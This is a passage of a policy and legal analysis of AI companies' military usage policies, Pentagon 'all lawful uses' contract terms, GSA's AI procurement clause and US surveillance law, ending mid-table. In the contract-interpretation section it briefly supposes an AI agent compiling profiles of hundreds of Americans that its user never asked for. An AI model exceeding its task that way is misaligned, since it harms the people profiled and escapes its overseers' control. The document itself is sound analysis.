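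Critics disagreed more about how much the new text mattered than about what it meant. Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of autonomous systems, said that the old policy clearly disallowed military activity, while the new one emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law. Much of warfare is lawful, so such a rule excludes little of it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought that the narrower wording left room to support military operations as long as nobody was developing a weapon in the strict sense. She called that distinction disingenuous because a weapon depends on the command systems around it. Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You* gave more ordinary examples of what the military could now do with OpenAI's models, such as writing software and helping analysts interpret data.

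In practice, the new wording made the rules depend on what the user is doing rather than who the user is. An army's use of ChatGPT had previously been suspect because the user was an army. An objector now has to point to a weapon, an injury or some other harm, which is hard to do when the model summarizes reports three steps away from an airstrike.

OpenAI's national security work grew quickly after that. In August 2024 Microsoft and Palantir began offering AI and analytics services to defense and intelligence agencies in classified environments, and Fortune (2024) reported that GPT-4 was at the center of the arrangement. Under its July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon, OpenAI would build prototypes to "improve military advantage", for purposes that included "warfighting", according to more than 400 pages of contract documents described in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With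 the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). An amendment dated February 27, 2026 provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military and allows their deployment to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands. Two years earlier, the company's public policy had explicitly prohibited the use of its models for warfare.

By then OpenAI was also negotiating terms for the Pentagon alone, and its *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes contract language against domestic surveillance of Americans. Both companies thus ended up with limits written into a government contract. Anyone could see OpenAI's rewrite by comparing the old and new pages, but it lifted the ban for every military that could open an account. Anthropic made exceptions only for agencies it had chosen, and outsiders could not follow how those exceptions grew.

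### Meta and Google

Meta's policy for Llama, a family of models that anyone can download, prohibited military, warfare and espionage uses. In November 2024 the company made an exception for US national security agencies and their contractors, and kept the prohibition for other users. Customers run Llama on their own computers, so Meta had no technical means of enforcing the prohibition. The exception therefore mainly gave law-abiding contractors permission to do what they were already technically able to do. The immediate stakes were modest, since much of the military's work with generative AI consisted of what Fortune (2024) described later that month as small projects and tests.

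In February 2025, Google dropped two commitments it had made in 2018, after employees protested against its work on Project Maven, the Pentagon program from which the Maven Smart System grew. The company had pledged not to build weapons or other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, and had ruled out surveillance that violates international norms. It justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI. Unlike a usage policy, which restricts customers, these commitments restricted Google itself, and removing them allowed it to take on military projects it had previously said it would refuse.

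Five months later, Google signed a prototype agreement with the Pentagon similar to OpenAI's. According to The Intercept, Google's tasks included briefing the department on adversaries' "AI tactics and techniques" and leading seminars on responsible AI. DW reported that Google was also part of the May 2026 agreements for classified networks, though none of this shows that Google has built a weapon.

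### Undisclosed exceptions and the developer's judgment

The main criticism of Anthropic's approach appeared within days of the Palantir announcement in November 2024, in an online debate among people who work on or follow AI safety. An Anthropic employee defended the partnership, giving a personal view in a post cleared with the company. The employee argued that anyone worried about catastrophic risks from AI had to engage with the US government, that shutting it out of AI was not a workable strategy, and that using Claude for intelligence analysis seemed "definitely fine". Some regular critics of Anthropic agreed, and one participant said that without commercial models the National Security Agency would probably train its own.

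Other participants objected that nothing in the announcement limited Claude to intelligence analysis. The employee checked internally and replied that the partnership was subject to the terms published in June, including the bans on weapons, disinformation and malicious cyber operations.

One critic found the wording of the help page ambiguous. The page introduces foreign intelligence analysis with the words "for example" and adds that all other restrictions remain. This could mean that those restrictions bind every government customer, or only that they remain in this one example and another agency could have a different exception. If Anthropic meant the first, the critic argued, it could easily promise to publish every exception it made. The critic also wanted some Anthropic staff to be able to review how agencies used the model, since a contract that nobody outside the agency can check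 gives little assurance. Another participant thought that people should not read usage policies as commitments, and expected Anthropic to allow weapons development if it became profitable enough.

The employee's answer may well have been accurate in November 2024, but it was a poor guide to the future, because the Pentagon's policy permitted offensive cyber operations by January 2026. Anthropic could say that an authorized military operation was never "malicious", so the June 2024 ban had not covered it. That reading would make the company look more consistent, but it would also confirm the critic's complaint that outsiders could not tell from the published wording what was allowed.

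The argument resumed in early 2026, when news reports of the dispute with the Pentagon said that Anthropic had two red lines. A European participant in another online debate concluded that disinformation was no longer one of them. The worry had a precedent, since the US military secretly ran a social media campaign in the Philippines during the Covid pandemic to discredit China's vaccine. The participant feared that Europeans would be targeted next, because the Trump administration was pressing Europe to give up Greenland.

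Defenders of Anthropic replied that its public policy prohibited misinformation and that the help page expressly kept that ban for government customers. They added that naming two red lines does not mean a company is comfortable with everything else. Their reading of the public documents was reasonable at the time. Lin's order later strengthened the critic's case, because a contract that keeps only two restrictions has no ban on disinformation. The critic's stronger claim, that Anthropic accepted such use, is still unproven. The order does not show whether the policy in force in January banned disinformation, and there is no public evidence that the Pentagon used Claude for it. Even without a contractual ban, Claude may still refuse because of its training.

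Anthropic has continued to treat such campaigns as serious misuse when other governments run them. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that government propaganda offices and state media outlets had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites, and it gathers the company's rules against such activity in a new section. The clause allowing exceptions for governments also applies to that section.

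Companies have some good reasons to keep exceptions confidential. An agency may not want its adversaries to know which tasks it gives a model, and contract terms are often commercially sensitive. These reasons justify withholding operational details but are less persuasive for broad categories of use. Lin's public order named offensive cyber operations and intelligence collection as permitted uses, and Amodei himself had listed cyber operations in a press statement. Anthropic could have published a list at that level of detail in 2025.

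Requests for documents have only partly filled the gap. The government heavily redacted many of the pages it gave The Intercept and blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's February 2026 amendment. The released documents from Google and xAI contain no such section, but this is weak evidence about their terms, because the government had not yet handed over those companies' contracts for classified networks.

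Sophia Goodfriend, who studies military uses of AI at Cambridge, told The Intercept that the contracts cast "some doubt" on the limits the companies say they have set. OpenAI responded that its signed agreement contains the restrictions it announced on mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Anthropic, Google and xAI did not comment. The 2025 agreements call for the companies to forecast the risks of their own models for the Pentagon. Khlaaf, by then at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, considers this a conflict of interest and wants independent assessors to do the forecasting.

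Her objection applies equally to the words "in Anthropic's judgment". A company deciding whether an agency's safeguards are adequate is also deciding whether to make a sale. Anthropic did turn down the Pentagon's terms in February 2026, even though doing so hurt the company badly, so its judgment is evidently not just a formality. But that refusal became public because the two sides fell out. When Anthropic and an agency agree to loosen a rule, neither has any reason to announce it.

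## What "all lawful uses" permits

An agency whose contract contains an all-lawful-uses term does not have to ask the developer for an exception, as it would if it wanted a use that a usage policy forbids. The developer's objection to a lawful use has no effect under the contract unless the two sides also agreed on a specific limit.

Hegseth made the term Pentagon policy in his January 9 memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every Pentagon contract for AI services.

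He did not supply that language or define "lawful", which left unclear whether a use must comply with the Pentagon's own directives to count as lawful. Directives are orders to the department's staff, who can be disciplined for disobeying them, but a use that breaks a directive does not necessarily break a law. A law firm writing on LexBlog, a network of legal blogs, took the memorandum to mean that the only usage limits left would be those "imposed by statute". In a speech on January 12, Hegseth spoke of AI employed "within the laws governing the activities of the department". Under either wording, the Pentagon could argue that a use is lawful even though one of its directives forbids it.

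### Who decides what is lawful

Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance is vague in borderline cases, but Anthropic wrote it and can argue about what it means. Under an all-lawful-uses term, any argument is about statutes, executive orders and court decisions, which the government's own lawyers interpret first. A military lawyer advises the commander, the Pentagon's general counsel advises the secretary, and the Justice Department can issue an opinion that the rest of the executive branch follows. A court may eventually disagree, but only if someone harmed by a secret program finds out about it and persuades a judge to hear the case.

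Courts can take years to decide that a government program is unlawful. The National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, based on a government interpretation of a counterterrorism law that a secret surveillance court accepted. Edward Snowden exposed the program in 2013, and in 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the law had never authorized it. Until that ruling, the government would have described the program as a lawful use.

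The term has practical advantages for a buyer. Statutes have definitions and decades of rulings to clarify them, whereas no court has interpreted "mass surveillance" in a company's usage policy. If every supplier accepts the same standard, commanders also do not have to check which supplier's model they are using before asking it a question.

### OpenAI's text of February 28

The day after its deal with the Pentagon, OpenAI published six sentences that it called "the relevant language" of the contract. It cited them among the protections for three red lines, but they are narrower than those red lines, which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

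The opening sentence lets the Pentagon use the model "for all lawful purposes". It also requires any use to comply with applicable law, meet operational requirements and follow "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The word "lawful" already covers compliance with applicable law, and operational requirements are largely whatever the military needs. The protocols could be a real limit, but the published text does not identify them, and the Pentagon could reasonably say it meant its own.

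OpenAI's red line on weapons has no conditions, but its contract bars the Pentagon from letting the model direct autonomous weapons on its own only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If no such rule covered a system that shoots down incoming drones, this clause would not stop the model from directing it, although the red line would. OpenAI argues that its cloud-only deployment rules out such uses anyway. The contract's ban on high-stakes decisions likewise covers only those that already "require approval by a human decisionmaker". If no rule requires an official to approve each new name on a watchlist, the ban does not stop the model from adding names by itself.

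An outsider normally cannot enforce the Pentagon's internal policies, but OpenAI can still claim a breach if the Pentagon ignores them, because its contract repeats them. OpenAI pointed out that it could then terminate the contract. It would have no such claim over a use that the policies allow.

The next sentence cites DoD Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, and requires "rigorous verification, validation, and testing" of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. This is a rule about quality, so a weapon that passes its tests satisfies it. The requirement may still matter because Hegseth's memorandum also created a "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute, including those in directives. Hegseth wanted "blockers" removed in several areas, including testing and certification. If the board waived the tests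 for a system that used OpenAI's model, OpenAI could argue that the contract still required them.

For intelligence work, the Pentagon promised to handle private information in compliance with the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches, and a list of other authorities. It already had to comply with all of them. The next sentence looks more like a new restriction. It forbids "unconstrained monitoring of U.S. persons' private information", but qualifies this with "as consistent with these authorities".

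Almost all monitoring by American agencies has some constraint, such as a time limit on keeping data or a requirement that a supervisor approve searches. A program that tracked millions of Americans under those two rules would not be "unconstrained" in the ordinary sense. OpenAI could reply that "unconstrained" means going beyond the constraints in the listed authorities. That reading is more sensible, but it makes the ban identical to existing law. Neither reading prohibits legal mass surveillance, and "private information" may also exclude data that anyone can buy.

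OpenAI wrote that the Pentagon considered mass domestic surveillance illegal, and that the contract "made explicit" that lawful use did not cover it. None of the six sentences explicitly excludes mass domestic surveillance. The text of February 28 does not contain the word "mass", and "surveillance" appears only in the name of a statute.

The last sentence rules out domestic law enforcement "except as permitted by the Posse Comitatus Act and other applicable law". That act generally bars the military from civilian policing. The other applicable law includes the Insurrection Act, which lets a president send troops to put down unrest. The contract would therefore permit the model's use in policing during such a deployment, the kind that most worries critics of the military's domestic role.

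### The additions of March 2

Three days after the deal, OpenAI announced two more, considerably stronger sentences. The first provides that the model "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". In the second, the Pentagon agrees that the first prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of these people, including by buying or using commercially acquired personal data.

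The new text does not contain the words "unconstrained", "private information" or "mass". Without "mass", deliberately tracking a single American would seem to be a breach. In that respect the text covers more than Anthropic's red line.

The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" narrow the restriction. When an intelligence agency listens to a foreigner's calls, it also hears any Americans on the line. Lawyers call this incidental collection, and the agency can say that it never intended to monitor those Americans. A later search of the recordings for one American's name is harder to describe as unintentional, but the government could argue that searching data it already holds is not "surveillance", a term that OpenAI's published text does not define.

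It is also unclear whose intention would count when an AI agent does something an official did not ask for. For example, an official might ask an agent to map a foreign influence campaign, and the agent might also assemble profiles of hundreds of Americans who shared the campaign's posts. The case for a breach is much stronger if the official then reads the profiles and keeps using them.

The main weakness of the March text is its opening phrase, "Consistent with applicable laws". OpenAI can read the phrase to mean that the ban is in keeping with those laws, while the Pentagon's lawyers can read it to mean that the ban covers only what those laws already prohibit. The lawyers would have reason to prefer their reading, because a flat ban would cover legal work that the Pentagon is unlikely to have given up, such as investigating an American officer suspected of spying.

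OpenAI has the better argument on the wording. A specific term in a contract ordinarily prevails over a general one like "all lawful purposes". The Pentagon can also legally buy a good deal of personal data, so mentioning commercial data would add very little if the ban only repeated the law. But that argument helps only if OpenAI learns of the use and is willing to confront the Pentagon over it.

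OpenAI also reported a commitment that its models would not serve the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, without a new agreement. The company described this commitment in its own words and did not include it in the contract language it quoted. The commitment restricts which agencies may use the models, but not what they may do with them. Combatant commands, which run military operations in a region or field, have their own intelligence staffs, so the February sentences on intelligence activities would still matter for them.

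### Whether the contract freezes today's law

If the limits on OpenAI's model depend on law and policy, the government might loosen them by changing either. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons "as they exist today", so use of its systems must meet current standards even if the government later relaxes them. If this is right, OpenAI's limits are much firmer than an ordinary all-lawful-uses term. However, the published text supports the claim for one document at most.

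| Authority | Who can change it | How the published text refers to it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Courts, by reinterpreting it | By name |
| National Security Act of 1947 and Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Congress | By name, with the year of passage |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Congress | By name |
| Executive Order 12333, on intelligence activities | The president | By number, with no date |
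| Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapons | The Pentagon | By number and date (January 25, 2023), in the sentence on testing |
| Rules requiring human control of weapons | Depends on the rule; the Pentagon for its own policy | As "law, regulation, or Department policy", with no name or date |

OpenAI's best evidence that the contract refers to a fixed version of the rules is the date on Directive 3000.09, which the two sides had no need to include if they meant whatever version was in force. But the date is in the sentence on testing. The ban on directing weapons applies where policy "requires" human control, and most readers would take the present tense to mean the policy at the time of use. The years in the names of the two surveillance statutes do not help OpenAI either, because they are part of the names. Congress has amended both laws many times, so a reader would not take the contract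 to mean the 1947 and 1978 versions.

Lawyers can freeze a standard in a contract by adding "as in effect on the date of this agreement". The published sentences contain nothing like that, though an unpublished clause might. Otherwise OpenAI would have to rely on its public explanation, which is good evidence of what OpenAI understood but weaker evidence of what the Pentagon agreed to.

In June 2026, four months after OpenAI signed its contract, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring. The memorandum also rescinded President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI in national security, which was still in effect when OpenAI signed. Any requirement for human control in the Biden memorandum may still apply to OpenAI's model if the contract fixed the rules as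 they stood in February 2026. Otherwise, any such requirement stopped applying under the contract in June, even though the contract's text had not changed.

The June memorandum prohibits using advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities" on US citizens, as quoted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The administration's earlier AI directives contained less restraint. But as with a license for lawful use, somebody still has to decide which surveillance is lawful. The memorandum also directs agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that show a repeated "pattern of conduct" inconsistent with administration policy. A developer that keeps objecting to uses the government considers lawful might fit that description.

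Much of what would settle these arguments is not public. OpenAI has published only eight sentences of the contract, and they do not define surveillance, set a procedure for deciding whether a use was lawful, or set a rule for what happens while that is being decided. The lack of such a rule could matter a great deal, because federal contractors usually have to keep working during a dispute with the government. OpenAI's "full discretion" over its safety stack, the technical safeguards it runs around the model, comes from the company's description and not from the contract sentences it quoted.

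### Google, xAI and the May agreements

Google reached its agreement for classified work in late April 2026. The Information, a technology news site, reported that the Pentagon may use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Engadget's *Google and the Pentagon sign classified deal* repeats the reported terms but notes that the full details are classified. Google went ahead with the deal even though close to 600 of its employees had signed an open letter opposing it, according to Fortune (2026).

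CGTN (2026), the Chinese state broadcaster, carried the reported wording of the limits. The parties agree that Google's system is not meant for mass surveillance at home or for autonomous weapons, and that it "should not be used for" either. The sentence counts choosing targets as part of autonomous weapons, and it ends with a condition, "without appropriate human oversight and control". This wording covers target selection, which OpenAI's published text does not mention, but it is weaker in other respects. Contracts normally use "shall not" or "will not" to create an obligation, while "should not" is closer to a recommendation. A statement about what a product is intended for may not bind anyone.

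The grammar is also ambiguous. The condition about human oversight might apply only to autonomous weapons, which would mean the parties have rejected domestic mass surveillance altogether. It might equally apply to both uses, which would make mass surveillance acceptable with appropriate human oversight. Google would find it hard to insist on the stricter reading, because the agreement reportedly gives it no right to control or veto the government's lawful operational decisions.

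Google must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks, which is probably the most consequential difference from OpenAI's deal. The Pentagon can therefore ask Google to change a filter that blocks a lawful request, whereas OpenAI says it decides how its own safeguards work. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) describes Google's contract as the more permissive of the two for this reason, and warns that without new laws such contracts could remain open to loopholes. The reports do not establish whether Google may refuse a particular change. The Pentagon seems to have wanted something comparable from OpenAI. Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports that it asked for "minimal refusal rates" in what OpenAI calls an early draft.

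Even less is public about xAI. Fortune reported that xAI had accepted "any lawful purpose" on classified networks before Google did, but did not describe any limits. There may be none, or they may not have leaked.

In its May announcement, the Pentagon used a single phrase, "lawful operational use", for all eight companies, including SpaceX, which had taken over xAI earlier in the year. The announcement, reported in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, did not include the text of any agreement.

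| Company | Permission, as announced or reported | Limits disclosed | Safety filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | Conditional ban on directing autonomous weapons; ban on intentional domestic surveillance | OpenAI says it keeps full discretion |
| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Statement against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight; no veto | Google must help adjust them on request |
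| xAI, now part of SpaceX | "Any lawful purpose" | None | Not public |
| NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle | "Lawful operational use" | None | Not public |

"Lawful operational use" is probably a press office's summary of several contracts with different wording. OpenAI and Google are among the eight companies, and nothing in the announcement suggests that they gave up the terms they had already negotiated. The phrase could instead be narrower than "all lawful purposes", since it omits "all" and "operational" might exclude some work.

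The phrase also means different things for different companies. For a developer, it concerns what customers may ask a model to do. Oracle, as a cloud host, mainly supplies the computers, so its promise is closer to agreeing not to interfere with customers' lawful use of them. Reflection, a startup, develops open models, so it would have the same trouble enforcing a usage limit as Meta has with Llama.

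Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser now at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group, told DefenseScoop that the announcement "smartly highlights upfront" the lawful use of these systems, and so acknowledges public anxiety about them. She thought the more pressing task was to train users not to delegate too much to the models. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) was more critical, saying that the deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses the models in military operations.

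Having several suppliers adds to that control. Michael told CNBC in May that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner". Several companies are on the same networks under similar terms, so if one developer resists a task, the Pentagon can take it to another, and each developer knows this when it negotiates.

### The civilian clause

Civilian agencies nearly got a stronger version of the term Hegseth ordered. On March 6, 2026, a week after the break with Anthropic, the General Services Administration (GSA) published a draft contract clause titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*. It would have given the government an irrevocable license, for the length of the contract, to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". It also provided that the system "must not refuse" to produce outputs or analyses because of the vendor's "discretionary policies".

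A license for lawful use stops the developer from objecting under its contract, but the model can still refuse to answer. The draft's ban on refusals would have only partly prevented this. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2026) concluded that the ban would affect filters and other guardrails that operate while the model is answering, if they go beyond what the law requires. The draft did not require a vendor to retrain its model or alter its weights (the numbers that store what it has learned), so refusals learned in training would apparently have remained.

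Another firm, Baker Botts, summarized the draft more bluntly as overriding vendors' safety policies. It gave the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the draft, the company would be responsible for its AI supplier's compliance with the whole clause, although its only agreement with that supplier was a standard online form it could not negotiate. This would have reversed the usual resale chain, since the reseller would have had to impose the government's permissions on the developer without the power to do so.

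The draft's last paragraph, however, allowed an agency and a contractor to revise several parts of the clause for an individual order, including the part with the license and the ban on refusals. A developer whose model the agency badly wanted might have negotiated its usage limits back in.

Industry objected strongly, and GSA dropped both provisions in a revised draft on June 17 (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, 2026). Under the replacement, the government could use the model only for the purposes and scope of work in the particular contract (Crowell & Moring, *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*, 2026). It would get the model's commercially available features, which presumably come with their commercial safeguards.

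Pullin and colleagues thought safeguards were still under pressure. The June draft required contractors to ensure that models followed "unbiased AI principles" and did not manipulate answers in favor of an ideology. The lawyers warned that this affected suppliers with built-in content moderation or safety policies, since an official might see a refusal as an ideological judgment. They advised contractors to keep records of government-related questions that commercial models declined to answer. In January, Hegseth had rejected both ideological "tuning" and usage policy constraints in the same paragraph.

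GSA issued the final clause at the end of September, and it took effect on October 19. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) lists neither the lawful-purpose license nor the ban on refusals among the changes since June. The clause now calls for "reasonable efforts" toward factual accuracy, and GSA has removed most uses of the phrase "unbiased AI principles". GSA adopted the clause as a class deviation, a change to its purchasing rules that it can apply before completing formal rulemaking. The clause therefore remains policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation after another round of public comment. Contracting officers may also add it to existing contracts.

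Will's later article, *'Hallelujah'* (2026), collects reactions from people who had commented on the drafts. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, responded "Hallelujah" to the removal of the "unbiased" language. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, also considered the clause much improved, but thought it left "a little bit of room" for an official to try to coerce a vendor.

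Usage policies are better protected under the final clause than under the March draft, but they are still not secure. The law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* that the clause prevails over any conflicting company policy or terms of service. A developer's ban on mass surveillance would not obviously conflict with a contract for summarizing benefit claims. The ban might conflict if an agency wrote surveillance into the scope of work, but the developer could then see this before agreeing to the contract.

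The final clause also requires contractors to notify the government within seven days of a material change that weakens a model's safety guardrails. Civilian agencies will therefore get notice of the kind of change that the Pentagon can ask Google to make.

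## What counts as mass surveillance of Americans

American law does not define "mass surveillance". Wittes (2026), in *The Situation*, supported Anthropic's lawsuit but warned that the company's wording did not match any legal category. Some surveillance of large numbers of people is legal, such as filming everyone who walks up to the Pentagon and comparing their faces with those of known terrorists. Targeting Americans' communications in bulk without warrants would be "wildly illegal". A ban on mass surveillance may therefore add a great deal to existing law or nothing, depending on the definition. Anthropic, OpenAI and the Pentagon all say they oppose mass surveillance, and they disagree mainly about data that agencies can buy.

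### Three meanings of one phrase

Anthropic has not published a definition of mass surveillance. In his February 2026 statement, Amodei supported the use of AI for lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence but objected to "mass domestic surveillance". His only example was the government buying records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations, which AI could assemble into a picture of anyone's life.

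According to a New York Times account of the final negotiations, cited in Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI’s role in mass surveillance*, Anthropic agreed that the NSA could use Claude on classified material collected under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act. It refused to allow the bulk collection and analysis of unclassified commercial data on Americans. In a memo quoted in techyes' *Anthropic pentagon discussions ai deal*, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about "analysis of bulk acquired data". He called that phrase the one line that exactly matched the scenario Anthropic feared most. Amodei was not a neutral witness, but his account fits the Times report. Anthropic seems to have regarded the analysis itself as surveillance, even if the agency had bought all the data legally.

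OpenAI has the same red line, but its executives explained it differently. When asked whether the contract would let the Pentagon gather or analyze commercial data at scale, Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, said the Pentagon "has no legal authority to do this". The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* (2026) showed that this was wrong by the Pentagon's own account. According to Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Mulligan also conceded that OpenAI "can't protect against a government agency buying commercially available data sets". The sentences OpenAI then added on March 2 restrict deliberate tracking of even one American and name commercially acquired data.

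The Pentagon's position is that the law already forbids mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, by an author at the Brennan Center, a civil liberties and legal policy institute, explains that this position leaves out purchased data and foreign intelligence programs that pick up Americans' messages. The government also uses "surveillance" to mean only the collection of data. Laperruque (2026) notes in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense* that officials have for more than a decade used this definition to defend searches for Americans in existing databases.

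Wittes suggested defining mass surveillance as covertly acquiring bulk data on Americans, legally or not, without a warrant or similar process. This would cover satellite images and medical records as well as communications, but not the analysis of data the government already holds. The definition would be much easier to apply than Anthropic's wording, but it would let Claude profile millions of people from a purchased database, as long as Claude had not helped acquire it. That would give up the protection that Anthropic reportedly refused to delete.

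### The law that the contracts cite

The Fourth Amendment prohibits unreasonable searches and seizures, and the government usually needs a warrant to search. Courts traditionally held that people lost this protection for records they gave to a bank or phone company. The Supreme Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), requiring a warrant for seven days of a phone's location records. It applied the same reasoning to a few hours of location data from Google in *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026).

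The Supreme Court held in *Chatrie* that police intruded on a protected interest when they "demand[ed]" the information, as quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States* (2026). An agency that buys the same information from a willing broker does not demand it, and the government maintains that it needs no warrant for such purchases. When Laperruque wrote in March, no independent court had ruled on that position, and the executive branch had never published its legal reasoning.

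The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) generally requires an order from a special court before the government wiretaps someone in the United States for intelligence purposes. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, lets agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without an individual order (Goitein, 2026, *Testimony of Elizabeth Goitein*). The court approves the program's procedures but not each target. There were nearly 350,000 targets in 2025, and if an American emails one of them, the NSA may collect the message. The agency has refused to estimate how often this happens.

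Section 702 lapsed on June 12, 2026, but collection continues under a one-year certification that the court approved in March. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) describes Congress's unresolved argument over whether to renew Section 702 through the annual defense bill and whether officials should need a warrant to search the collected messages for an American.

Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs most intelligence collection outside FISA. It permits bulk collection abroad without a specific target or court supervision. Under one such program, the NSA recorded nearly every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. According to Laperruque, the order is also the authority for data purchases. A 2022 report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, cited by Bang and Gallagher, found that agencies treated purchased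 data as "publicly available information", which they could acquire and analyze without a warrant.

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the military to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress authorizes it. Courts have mostly applied it to direct policing, such as arrests and searches. The act does not generally stop the military from collecting information for its own purposes, and another statute lets commanders give police information gathered in ordinary operations. A military analyst who used a model to list likely protesters would not clearly break the act, though soldiers who arrested them might.

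### Anthropic's argument and the Pentagon's reply

Anthropic's case for a limit beyond the law has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Agencies can lawfully obtain large amounts of scattered data about Americans.
2. AI can cheaply join that data into detailed profiles.
3. Existing law was not written for this and does not prevent it.
4. A contract limited only by law therefore permits what the red line forbids.

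There is strong evidence that agencies obtain the data. The Defense Intelligence Agency bought Americans' phone location data, and the Pentagon told Senator Ron Wyden that the agency's lawyers had approved this. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several military branches have reportedly paid for access to a database of internet traffic that grows by over 100 billion records a day.

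The legality of all this is less certain, because a court could still extend *Chatrie* to purchases. But Anthropic's argument does not depend on whether one does, because until a court rules, an official working under an all-lawful-uses term will follow the government's lawyers, who consider the purchases legal. The House passed a bill in 2024 to ban many such purchases, but the Senate never took it up.

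Agencies could already use programs such as Palantir's Gotham to combine datasets and show a person's routines and contacts, usually by matching a shared name or phone number. Language models improve on this because they can also recognize people from the content and style of their writing. Just Security describes studies in which AI agents matched pseudonymous accounts to LinkedIn profiles and identified people in interviews from which researchers had removed identifying details. Other studies found that models could infer political views not stated in a text.

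These studies show what models can do, but they provide little evidence of what the Pentagon has done with them. The profiles could also be wrong. One study found that five language models overestimated by 20% to 60% the chance that their answers were correct. An unreliable profile is less useful as intelligence, but its errors can still put someone on a watchlist.

Amodei stated the third premise in an email to the Pentagon, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California quoted in its order. He also worried that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. The search rules for Section 702 show why existing safeguards may not fit AI. To look up an American, an analyst normally has to enter a name, email address or other identifier, and the system records it. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* points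 out that a model asked who is organizing a protest could produce a name no analyst had entered. Intelligence reports also replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1", but a model might work out from context who is meant.

The government's 2024 rules on commercial data call for extra protection of sensitive datasets, but each agency decides what counts as a "substantial" volume of Americans' information and which protections to apply. The law can change, as *Chatrie* showed, but that decision came eight years after *Carpenter*.

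Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, replied that the law already barred mass surveillance of Americans and that the department did not want to conduct it. He told Pirate Wires (2026) that the Pentagon was not the FBI or the Department of Homeland Security and that such surveillance was "not our business". According to CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud*, he offered to acknowledge the relevant laws in the contract but would not include a specific ban, and said that "at some level, you have to trust your military to do the right thing".

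Some outsiders found the denial plausible. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), Owen Daniels of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology said it "seems unlikely" that the Pentagon wanted Claude for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. But an Army program from the Vietnam War gives some reason for doubt. Its roughly 1,500 agents kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, including civil rights and antiwar activists.

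The stronger objection is that Michael's reply doesn't address Anthropic's concern. In the same Pirate Wires interview, he defended buying databases on the grounds that AI companies themselves buy data and scrape the internet "at mass scale". Anthropic is open to that charge of inconsistency, but a company cannot put someone on a watchlist or send troops to a protest. Michael's defense also confirms that the two sides disagreed about a real activity. If surveillance excludes purchased data, he can truthfully say that mass surveillance is illegal, and Anthropic can still truthfully say that the Pentagon wants permission for what Anthropic calls mass surveillance.

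### Four cases

The table shows how Anthropic's ban and OpenAI's published text would apply to four uses, assuming the government considers each use legal. Anthropic's exact contract language is not public, so the Anthropic column is based on Amodei's statement and the reports of the negotiations.

| Use | Anthropic's ban | OpenAI, February 28 | OpenAI, with the March 2 additions |
|---|---|---|---|
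| Location data bought from brokers | Covered when it concerns Americans in bulk | Probably not covered | Covered if officials deliberately track Americans; otherwise unclear |
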